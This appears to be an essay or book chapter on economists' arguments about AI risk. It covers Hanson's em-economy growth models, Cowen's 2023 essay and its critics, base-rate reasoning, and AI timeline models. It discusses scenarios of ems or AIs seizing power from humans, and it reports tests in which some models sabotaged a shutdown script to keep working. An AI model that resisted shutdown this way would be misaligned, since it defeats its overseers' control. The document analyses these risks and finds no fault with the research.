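
### How fast the economy would grow

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson took a standard growth model and let machines do human jobs. With his numbers, before machines replace workers,

growth of output = (*a* + 0.25*h* + 0.02*c*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

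Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), *h* is the growth of the human workforce (1.5 percent) and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent, which halves their price every two years). The decimals measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. The result is 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers:

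growth of output = (*a* + 0.27*c*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

That gives growth of 45 percent a year and a doubling time of 18 months. The numerator grows fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator shrinks by half because the economy can use its output to make more workers, as it already does to make factories. If people keep paying for some services only because a human provides them, and those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

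Human wages rise for a long time in this model before they fall. While computers do few jobs, better computers make the remaining jobs more valuable, much as mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers. Wages drop when machines become good enough for a large block of jobs at once, which Hanson thought likely with ems because they would be about as good as people at most things. Healthy wages today are consistent with both his model and the view that machines will go on helping workers forever, so they are not evidence for or against him.

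A doubling time of eighteen months is already far outside experience, and *The Age of Em* has the economy doubling every month. Hanson gives two reasons. The first is that a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could still copy itself in about five weeks. The second reason comes from economic history.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson began in 1998 and revised in 2000, fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred curve combines three periods of exponential growth. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier period, although brain size is not a measure of output.

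| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If growth speeds up in the next mode by one of the same three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson also assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, which by one way of counting puts the start of the next mode at around 2070.

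This is a very weak inference from two jumps, or three with the brains. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two population estimates, from which he inferred output. The industrial figure is shaky too, because 6.3 years is the doubling time his curve was approaching, and the world has never reached it. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote and now takes about 25, so growth has moved away from the curve. In IEEE Spectrum he started from 15 years, and a speedup of 60 to 250 times would then give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, which is slower than the "week to a month" in the same essay.

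The choice of curve matters even more. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the curve he preferred. Extrapolated in the same way, the sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. When he tested both curves on data up to 1900, the sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve forecast 22-fold. The 1998 growth model paper cites another of his projections, with a median date of around 2025 for the change to a doubling time of one or two years, which hasn't happened. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* who had modelled the same history wondered whether data this bad could support anything better than verbal argument.

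Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, because zoning, natural resources and any job that ems did badly would hold the economy back. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that standard growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that the growth rate has jumped more than fiftyfold twice before. The argument from growth models is better than the one from history because it gives a cause for the acceleration, and a critic can add Caplan's bottlenecks to the model and see how much acceleration remains.

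### Why the ems might leave humans alone

In an em economy, returns on capital would be enormous. If output doubled monthly and investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But a person with no investments would have nothing, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries today. In 1994 Hanson advised people to spread their savings across many kinds of asset, and governments, if they had to act, to tax uploads rather than ban them.

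The retired humans would depend on the ems to respect their property. Hanson compares these humans to today's pensioners. Workers could kill the old and take their savings, but they don't, partly because this would wreck the legal and financial system that protects everybody else, and partly because they know and like old people. Similarly, short people don't rise up against tall people, because other groups, such as blond people, might be attacked next. Hanson argues that wars and revolts tend to break out between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted ems to live, work, borrow and trade under the same laws as humans, and thought it unwise to enslave them or banish them to space.

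Caplan's objection was about speed. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so many generations of ems would pass within one human year. If each had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, Caplan put the chance per human year at about 40 percent. That requires a hundred generations. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, and the figure would be 18 percent. It's still an alarming number for a single year. (The whole em era, by Hanson's guess, might last a year or two before something else replaces it.)

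Hanson partly answers this in the book. Ems lose their mental flexibility after a subjective century or more and retire to much slower speeds, so fast ems would know that they too will one day be slow and easy to rob. This gives them a reason to keep the rules, though they could also write rules that protect slow ems and leave humans out. But after the two men debated in October 2016, Caplan reported in another Econlib post that Hanson had put the chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant *at most* 30 percent. Even with that correction, a leading critic of foom was allowing for a risk, if ems are created, as large as many risk proponents' p(doom).

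Caplan wasn't worried, because he thought employers would copy the most docile people they could find and own them as slaves. In a later Econlib post, he argued that cheap copying would remove the main selfish reason for treating workers better, which is that bosses don't know how much their workers can do. An owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they achieve and hold every other copy to that standard.

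Hanson answered that enslaving ems would hardly be profitable, because when a free em earns little more than its hardware costs, an owner saves almost nothing by not paying it. He added in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that he had found no research on productivity that favoured robot-like workers or tortured slaves. He had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged it 80 percent wrong. Hanson, scoring the same answers, got 63 percent, or 31 percent excluding Caplan's belief in robot-like ems. So most of the quarrel was about what kind of mind wins in a competitive market, and neither had evidence from a market where people could freely copy minds.

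Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, saw a danger in how well copies might cooperate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he considered ems who don't mind being deleted as long as their copies carry on. Their owner or leader could save one when it was freshest, run a copy for an hour's work, delete it and start another. They could also try thousands of training methods and keep only the best result. Such groups would outbid more self-concerned ems for hardware. They would also be frightening in war, because they could replace their members from saved copies and so might launch a surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but also 90 percent of their own side. Losses that large would give ordinary people every reason to hold back. Shulman also saw a benefit, because teams of copies with known and stable loyalties could enforce treaties.

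Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argued that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs drift apart, and replacing them all with one standard version loses what they have learned. He also argued that contracts and property rights already deliver most of the gains from cooperation, and concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours but would not span the world. His own later book, though, describes much of what Shulman's argument requires. In it, most wages go to about 1,000 clans of copies, ems trust their clan more than people trust their families, and most ems are short-lived copies who see their own ending as something like forgetting an afternoon. A thousand clans are still far from a single ruler, but they could conspire against humans more easily than billions of strangers could.

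### AI as humanity's descendants

In April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI research, Hanson applied the same thinking to AI in general. His post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* compared AIs with future humans. People's values change over generations, and nobody today has a guarantee that their great-great-grandchildren will share theirs. A faster economy would bring that much change within one lifetime. Most people who responded feared unaligned AIs far more than unaligned human descendants, and Hanson complained that they could hardly explain why.

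Hanson's later, longer essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) treats AIs as humanity's "mind children" and discusses the fears from most to least reasonable. He takes seriously the fear that AI will suddenly do most jobs and that people who own neither AIs nor the things AIs need could then starve. He proposes insurance against such sudden job losses, paid from a worldwide portfolio of these assets. He also accepts that AIs may slowly grow richer than humans and end up running civilisation, but finds this less objectionable if they earn their position under the same rules as everyone else. Owners might struggle to supervise AIs that manage their property, as shareholders do with company managers, but Hanson knew of no economic research showing that the resulting losses grow with the manager's intelligence.

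Hanson next discusses violent revolution, leaving foom for last. If AIs seized only their own freedom, their owners would lose little, since AI wages would be close to subsistence. A revolution in which AIs seized everything could kill most humans. Hanson says that any sufficiently strong coalition might attempt such a revolution, with or without AI, and that law and the fear of being the next victim do more to prevent it than kindness does.

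The essay again assumes gradual change and many competing firms, which test their AIs because they pay for the damage. Under those conditions, he argues, firms and their customers roughly choose the values that AIs act on. When somebody reposted *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* on LessWrong, one commenter picked out this claim as the crux and replied that current methods cannot choose an AI's values even roughly. Another thought that GPT-4 was plainly better behaved than the raw model it came from, so its makers must have chosen something. Both may be right, because good behaviour in ordinary use is what developers can measure, and a revolution would not be ordinary use. Hanson's answer is that humans can also behave strangely in new situations, which is why organisations test for it. But humans who seize power still need other humans to do the work afterwards, and capable enough AIs might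 not. (Economists have modelled when an AI would gain more from trade than from conquest.)

### Learned models came first

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he explained that he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that pace, AI would reach human level two to four centuries after the field began. Deep learning has made that estimate look badly wrong, and nobody has yet emulated even a mouse brain.

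Emulation research has made progress, mostly in scanning. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Models of brain cells lag behind, as Hanson thought they might. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning, and researchers have had to fill in such details with simple assumptions. A model of the fly brain built this way correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, but it is still far from an emulation that could do a human worker's job.

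The wage argument also applies to trained AI models. Developers can copy them even more easily than ems, and the 1998 growth model never depended on where the machine intelligence came from. Hanson's reasons for expecting humans to survive apply less well to AIs. An em would remember a human childhood and might have human friends and family. Hanson counted on such ties, along with shared laws, to keep peace. In Quillette, he replied that developers will make AIs think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and he still hoped that ems might prove cheaper than AIs for many important tasks.

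## Tyler Cowen's argument from the history of technology

Hanson expects people to survive the arrival of AI because competition and shared laws will hold it in check. In March 2023 Tyler Cowen also recommended going ahead with AI, but without describing any particular future. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead, that AI is such a technology, and that America should build it anyway. Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and the economist and blogger Noah Smith replied within days.

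### What Cowen argued

Cowen begins by arguing that Americans, apart from the very old and those who fought in Korea or Vietnam, have lived under two unusual conditions. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and technology did not change radically. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". He argues that AI is now ending the second condition, and that events in Ukraine or Taiwan may end the first.

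Cowen argues that nobody who saw Gutenberg's printing press had any real idea what it would do. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also played a part in the Wars of Religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He would still take the press "in a heartbeat", and he thinks people were right to go ahead with fire too. He concludes that no one can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of such inventions, so every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is improbable.

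Cowen also offers an explanation for why clever people become pessimists. He argues that destruction is much easier to describe than how a whole society will function after a great change, so the longer people talk about the future, the worse it looks to them. People who warn about AI risk therefore have good reason to distrust some of their pessimism, though they can't tell from this argument how much to discount.

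Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that people cannot avoid such uncertainty, because the quiet period is ending whatever happens with AI. For him, the remaining question is whether they gain anything in return. He expects AI to bring immense benefits, help somewhat with other existential risks, and prolong American leadership. If America waits, he expects China to build it instead, and he sees no hope of an international agreement when governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

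Cowen therefore claims that nobody can forecast the effects of AI and that America should proceed, but the second claim does not follow from the first. If nobody can forecast them, then nobody knows that AI will prolong American leadership, or that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as Cowen also writes. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, pointed out that it is already a prediction to say that AI will overturn most people's lives as unpredictably as fire did. Cowen could answer that he rules out only specific predictions and that these are broad ones, but then people who warn of AI risk may make broad predictions too.

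### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarized Cowen's essay as arguing that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring to have no idea what will happen.

Alexander struggled to find a better version of the argument, so he tried three. One is that the base rate for things that kill humanity is very low and uncertain arguments can't shift it much. He replied that nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines smarter than people, and that Cowen had not shown why one comparison is better than another.

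In another version, extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1 percent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might be long dead. This argument wrongly treats every story as equally likely and equally specific, so anyone could halve the estimated risk by thinking up another hundred stories. It is close to what Cowen wrote, that the risk of AI catastrophe is a distant possibility like every other future and so "should not impress you very much".

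The last version of the argument is that people are entitled to assume there is no danger until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no good evidence that it didn't spread between humans either.

These answers are convincing, but Alexander then makes a similar mistake himself. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. By that rule, someone who knows nothing about bloxors should also give 50 percent to their being red, 50 percent to their being green and 50 percent to their being blue, which adds up to 150. Ignorance alone doesn't lead to 50 percent any more than it leads to 1 percent. Alexander's own estimate of the risk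 from AI at the time, 33 percent, came from thinking about the question at length, and he complained that Cowen had given no number at all. (Whether anyone can put a meaningful number on this is a separate dispute.)

Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine, and he expected a large absolute amount of harm. In his summary, Alexander put those words between two quotations from Cowen's essay. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 270* that Cowen had replied, that he had responded in turn, and that they were arguing partly about whether he had misunderstood the essay. Alexander's charge does apply to Cowen's step from "nobody can foresee this" to "this is a distant possibility", but not to Cowen's case for going ahead, which depends on there being no way to stand still.

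A reader of Mowshowitz's reply noted that real agnosticism should make people who are sure of safety more worried and people as sure of doom as Yudkowsky less certain. Cowen's essay has force against people who put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, but much less against Alexander, who thought humanity would probably survive.

### Predicting the outcome without the details

Mowshowitz responds to the essay paragraph by paragraph in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He agrees with Cowen about nearly every technology of the past 10,000 years, and about GPT-4, then the newest model. He disagrees about AI that is more intelligent than people, because he thinks it will no longer be a tool.

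Mowshowitz also disputes Cowen's history. He argues that an observer at the first campfire could not have predicted steel or railways, but might well have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. He finds this forecast in the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire because it would let them displace the gods. Similarly, he thinks one can predict that something much more intelligent than people, which runs faster and can copy itself, will end up in control, even if one can't predict how.

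Cowen mocks nine-part arguments built on concepts from old LessWrong posts. Mowshowitz replies that his worry doesn't depend on such arguments. He gives the well-known fast scenarios a much higher probability than Cowen does, but he also thinks most other futures with very powerful AI are bad for humans. In his view, humans survive only if many particular things go right.

So Cowen treats survival as the normal case and catastrophe as the exception, and Mowshowitz does the reverse. Mowshowitz's reason is that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would contain little that people value. That is true, but developers don't pick a mind at random. They train it on human writing and correct what they dislike. Mowshowitz's conclusion requires the second premise of the general case for AI risk, that this process will fail, and counting possible minds doesn't establish that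 premise.

His fire example still weakens Cowen's claim about ignorance, because people can sometimes foresee who will gain power from a technology even when they can't foresee its uses. The printing press is a poor test of this because all the readers and printers were human.

### Was the recent past quiet?

Noah Smith liked the essay but rejected its starting point. In a tweet of 28 March, preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, he wrote that people had been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade. Mowshowitz agreed. In his lifetime, people had gone from using rotary telephones to, for most people he knew, spending the day on phones and computers. He also thought Covid had transformed daily life in March 2020 faster than any earlier event he could think of.

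Economists usually measure technological change by how much more people produce with the same labour and capital, and by that measure change in the United States has been slow for half a century. Cowen argued this in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. Smith and Mowshowitz were thinking of how people spend their days, which did change a great deal.

The disagreement has little bearing on extinction. If Smith is right, the record contains one more radical technology that did not kill everyone. But his view would also weaken Cowen's case for proceeding, which is that a long calm is about to end and people should at least get something in return. If there was no calm, people have already been through radical change and kept some ability to choose what comes next.

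### Whether anyone can wait

The policy claim could hold even if Cowen gave up the claim about ignorance. Mowshowitz shows this with numbers he does not endorse: a 50 percent chance that humanity dies if America builds the decisive AI, and a 75 percent chance if China does. If China is certain to build it unless America does, America should go ahead, though Mowshowitz would want it to do so with a heavy heart and without pretending that the 50 percent is close to zero.

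That result assumes China is certain to build the AI if America holds back. Suppose instead that China builds it with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then carries a risk of 0.75*q*, which is below 50 percent whenever *q* is less than two-thirds. Cowen treats *q* as nearly 1. Mowshowitz doubted that China could do much more than imitate American work, and he thought that talk of an unavoidable race would make the race faster and less safe. Chinese companies have since come within months of the best American models, which supports Cowen on China's abilities but doesn't settle whether China would continue alone if America offered to stop.

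In April 2023 Cowen gave further reasons on Marginal Revolution (2023) against trying to slow AI down. He quoted a LessWrong discussion in which members of the AI safety community said their ideas had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He called the risk proponents "de facto the greatest accelerationists". He also argued that the more they talked about doomsday, the more AI would become a matter for the national security establishment, and he doubted they would like what that establishment did. In May he posted EconTalk's summary of his interview with Russ Roberts in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). According to the summary, he thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

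These arguments are more specific than those in the March essay, and they are forecasts of how governments and companies will respond to a campaign over several years. Cowen has better evidence for them than anyone has about superintelligence, but he can't object to other people's medium-term forecasts simply because they are medium-term.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought the choice was badly framed. During the pandemic, he wrote in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the loudest camps wanted either to lock down forever or to let the virus spread, but it was a crash vaccine programme that helped. He proposed a similar programme for AI alignment. Cowen is closer to this position than his talk of taking "the plunge" suggests. He supports work on alignment, as he would work to improve any other technology, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures,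 his grant programme.

### What the record of past alarms contains

Many people who have never read Cowen's essay use a simpler version of its argument, that people have always panicked about new technology and always been wrong. When The Free Press reprinted the essay in May 2023, the editor asked in the introduction whether Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google and was warning of its dangers, would one day be remembered alongside those who thought the typewriter would ruin romance. A commenter on the newsletter of Human Progress, a project that documents rising living standards, argued that people have always benefited from pursuing knowledge their ancestors feared, so the burden of proof lies with those who fear a greater intelligence.

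This record is mostly a collection of anecdotes, and people tend to repeat the ones that now sound silly. The psychologist Amy Orben studied the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), but she asked why researchers start from scratch with each new worry about young people and technology, from radio to social media. She did not count how many warnings came true. Hardly anyone who worried about typewriters or radio serials expected them to kill everybody, so those false alarms are weak evidence for how to treat a warning of extinction.

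Counting past technologies gives a better base rate for catastrophe than counting past panics. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. But no evidence could raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero, so a forecaster needs a way to turn a record of no extinctions into a small positive probability.

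The usual way is Laplace's rule of succession. Let *p* be the chance that a major new technology ends humanity. Laplace's rule treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance that *n* technologies in a row leave humanity alive is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the rule weights each value of *p* by that amount and takes the average. With both integrals running from 0 to 1,

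∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Suppose there have been fifty such technologies. The chance that the next one ends humanity is then 1/52, or about 2 percent. That is far below Alexander's 33 percent, but in a world of eight billion people it still amounts to an expected loss of about 150 million lives.

An economist should object to the starting point of Laplace's rule, which gives the first technology a 50 percent chance of ending humanity and gives humanity only a 1 in 51 chance of surviving all fifty. Nobody would believe the wheel had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone might instead start with a chance of 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as if it rested on about a thousand earlier cases. After fifty safe technologies, that estimate would fall only to 1 in 1,050. Almost all the reassurance comes from the starting belief, which for wheels and typewriters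 rests on nobody being able to think of a way they could kill everyone. Risk proponents do describe a way AI could, so the argument depends on whether their description is right.

A rule that is nearly always correct can still be useless for the case that matters. In *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's example of a security guard at a pillow shop that burglars break into once every decade or two. Almost every noise the guard hears is the wind. If he hears two noises a week and there is one burglary in fifteen years, he can ignore them all and be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but he will miss the burglary, the only event he was hired to notice.

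A passage quoted in the comments at Astral Codex Ten applies the same thought to AI models. Critics say that safety researchers feared models trained with 10^23 computing operations, which turned out to be safe, and then feared models trained with 10^24, which were safe too. Each new model adds a safe case, but if the danger begins only above some level of ability, these cases are little evidence about it, just as ten small vans crossing a bridge are little evidence that it will hold a forty-tonne lorry.

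### Tools or successors

The argument so far assumes that AI belongs on a list of inventions. Alexander proposed a different list, of more intelligent species that arose from earlier ones, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. By his count this has happened about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. He wanted to show that anyone can play "reference class tennis", and that choosing between the lists takes as much argument as the original question did. He didn't claim that his own comparison was the right one.

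Laplace's rule gives very different answers for different lists. The counts of fifty and five below are invented for illustration, and the other two are Alexander's rough figures.

| What counts as a similar case | Cases | Ended in extinction | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Radical technologies | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Technologies that experts warned could end humanity | 5 | 0 | 14% |
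| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI belongs with the fifty technologies, and gives the other 10 percent to the successor species, ends up with an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of that comes from the successor species comparison, even though they think it is probably wrong.

The economists' best reply is that the count in the last row is flawed. Early humans did not design their successors, test them or sell them to customers. *Homo erectus* survived for more than a million years alongside other human species, and Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, so "wiped out" is too simple. A commenter on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten made the same point as Carlsmith about chimpanzees and mice, and concluded that humans are the only case in which greater intelligence brought general control. The commenter attributed this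 to a difference in kind between human and animal intelligence, and saw no evidence that AI could differ as much from human intelligence.

This reply lowers the 93 percent a good deal, but it doesn't show that AI is a tool. The blog Further or Alternatively tried to show that in March 2023 by separating things that are dangerous if left to themselves, such as hippos, smallpox and fire, from things that are dangerous only when people misuse them, such as knives and grand pianos. It put AI in the second group because computers had become enormously better at chess, drawing and conversation without once objecting to being switched off.

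That argument was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and better than a list of old panics, because it was based on what AI systems do. Later evidence has weakened it. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script in a number of test runs so they could keep working. The tests were artificial and the models posed no threat to anyone, but the results count against the author's claim that there was "not a peep".

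AI could also be more than a tool without being an enemy. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes advanced AIs as a new class of sapient beings but predicts that humans will coexist peacefully with them.

### Nobody observes their own extinction

Anyone who looks back at the history of technology will find that humanity survived it, even if the odds were terrible, because nobody would be left to look if humanity had died out. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and it may make the record of survival much weaker evidence than it seems.

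Suppose that each of fifty technologies had a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all fifty would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If every technology were harmless, the chance would be 100 percent. On ordinary reasoning, survival therefore favours the harmless world by about thirteen to one. The objection is that anyone who checks the record, in either world, will find that humanity survived, so they can't use the record to tell which world they are in.

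Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds himself alive after they fire. He could not have observed his own death, but he should suspect that they meant to miss. If that is right, survival still counts as evidence of safety.

Economists' more practical answer is to look at disasters that leave survivors. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, some should have killed a third or a half of it, and people would remember. No technology has done so. Even the Second World War, fought with modern industrial weapons, killed about 3 percent of the world's population. This argument works well for dangers that vary in scale, such as weapons and pollution, but less well for the kind of takeover Yudkowsky describes, in which an AI does nothing alarming until it can win. Carlsmith, who expects smaller failures first,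 should find the argument more persuasive than Yudkowsky would.

### Warnings that people acted on

Some past alarms look foolish now only because people took them seriously. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of these gases, and the layer is recovering. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead after concluding that it could not.

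The economists can reply that the precautions were usually limited. Governments banned certain gases, for example, but still allowed refrigerators. The scientists who gave the warnings also named a mechanism that other scientists could check. Cowen asked for something similar a few weeks after his essay, when he called for a published model of AI risk. The economists can also point to past cases of excessive caution. Mowshowitz concedes that the technologies societies have stopped or slowed were mostly good ones, with exceptions such as biological weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous.

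That is a strong argument against a general habit of stopping technologies, but it changes what the base rate measures. The fifty safe technologies were safe in societies that ran tests, passed laws and sometimes gave technologies up, so their record supports going ahead with AI only if AI gets similar precautions. Cowen and Aschenbrenner could both accept that, but they would disagree about how much precaution is enough. The record can't settle this, because nobody knows which of the fifty would have gone badly without precautions.

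### The argument in 2026

Cowen returned to his claim about ignorance in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026). He was arguing with people who expect an AI catastrophe but decline to bet on it in financial markets. Some of them say it will come too suddenly and secretly for anyone to profit. Cowen asked how, in that case, they could be "so clued in to the future now", and called their position obviously absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory.

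Cowen argues against a narrower position here than in 2023, and his argument is better for it. Someone who is certain that the catastrophe will be sudden, and that nothing beforehand will move markets, is claiming to know a great deal about an event nobody has seen. But a risk proponent doesn't have to be certain. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to a sudden catastrophe and a 10 percent chance to a slow one claims no special insight into the timing, and has grounds for worry in either case. This person still has to answer Cowen's question, though, because an investor could profit from the slow catastrophe.

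## The demand for a formal, peer-reviewed model

In March 2023 Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. Seven weeks later, on EconTalk, he asked the people who expect a catastrophe to produce a model of one. He said that anyone can look at the models of climate change and COVID, judge them, and compare them with data. He had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that, after about twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out."

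The two positions fit together awkwardly. Someone who thinks the long-run effects of AI are unforeseeable can still ask for a model without expecting a forecast, but has little reason to trust anybody's assumptions about those effects. It is hard to see what kind of model could have changed Cowen's mind.

### What Cowen asked for in print

In *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, a Bloomberg column published the same month, Cowen (2023) complained that he heard no systematic cost-benefit analysis of AI that counted the asteroids it might deflect and the diseases it might cure as well as the dangers. He also wanted somebody to model how many different AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do, and wrote that such analyses were "not very far along, much less tested against data". He contrasted this with the minimum wage, where economists at least have "broadly commensurable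 models and empirical studies".

Economists have argued about the minimum wage for decades, so the example shows what he expected a model to achieve. In the textbook model of a competitive market, a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment. If a single employer dominates the local market and holds wages down, a minimum wage can increase employment. Both sides therefore know that they should measure how much power employers have over wages, and although they still disagree about the answer, they can look for evidence in payroll records.

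At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen, in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, noted that it came with "no accompanying white paper or set of policy recommendations". He thought scientists who had spotted a large asteroid heading for Earth would have had very specific advice about how to deflect it. In November, in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives, he wrote that the pessimists had no body of peer-reviewed research like the one behind climate change, and that in another context people might call this "pseudo-science".

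Cowen was by now asking for stated assumptions, equations, a test against data and acceptance by a journal. Few works on any subject have all four. Carlsmith states his assumptions but does not test them, though economics journals also publish a lot of untested theory.

### Models of when AI arrives

Risk proponents answered on their forums that models already existed. The best known was the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explained in February 2026, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how fast developers were gaining access to that amount of computation. She estimated the amount required by averaging several very different guesses. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. Another, 10^45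 operations, was based on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

The date then follows from a division:

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(*g*)

Here *g* is the factor by which "effective" computation grows each year. It combines more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more. On Cotra's figures, *g* was about 3.6, and the wait is 22 years. (Her own median date was later, in the 2050s.)

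Cotra had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year. In 2025 John Crox compared her figures and those of a later model with data from the research group Epoch AI, and found that algorithms had improved by about 200 percent a year. Changing that one number in the example cuts the wait from 22 years to 13. Correcting the smaller errors as well brings *g* to 10.7 and the wait to just under 12 years.

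Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of how far the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell over seven years, then adjusted it downwards. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Because she had written the number down, others could challenge it. A blogger called Nostalgebraist identified this part of the model as weak long before Crox had the data, and Marius Hobbhahn, who later led Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

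It is less clear whether she was right about the computation needed. According to Astral Codex Ten, her average has held up well. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds the arrival of AI that can do the rest. The loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrections move it to 2030. The model also looks more like economics than Cotra's does, because it divides work into tasks, lets computers take them over one by one, and tracks the resulting investment. In Davidson's median case, about three years pass between AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

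But neither model contains a variable for the AI's goals or its effects on people. If both were exactly right, a reader would know when the first premise of the argument comes true and how long people would have to react, but not whether the systems are misaligned. Cowen already accepted most of the first premise, and he could fairly say that these were not models of how the world ends.

### Carlsmith's premises as a model

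Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent covers the whole path, and readers can easily see how changing one of its six probabilities affects the total. Halving the 40 percent he gave to the second premise lowers the total from 5.1 to 2.6 percent, and doubling it raises the total to 10.3 percent. Certainty about this premise would raise it to 12.8 percent, the most that any single change can produce, because none of his other figures is lower than 40 percent.

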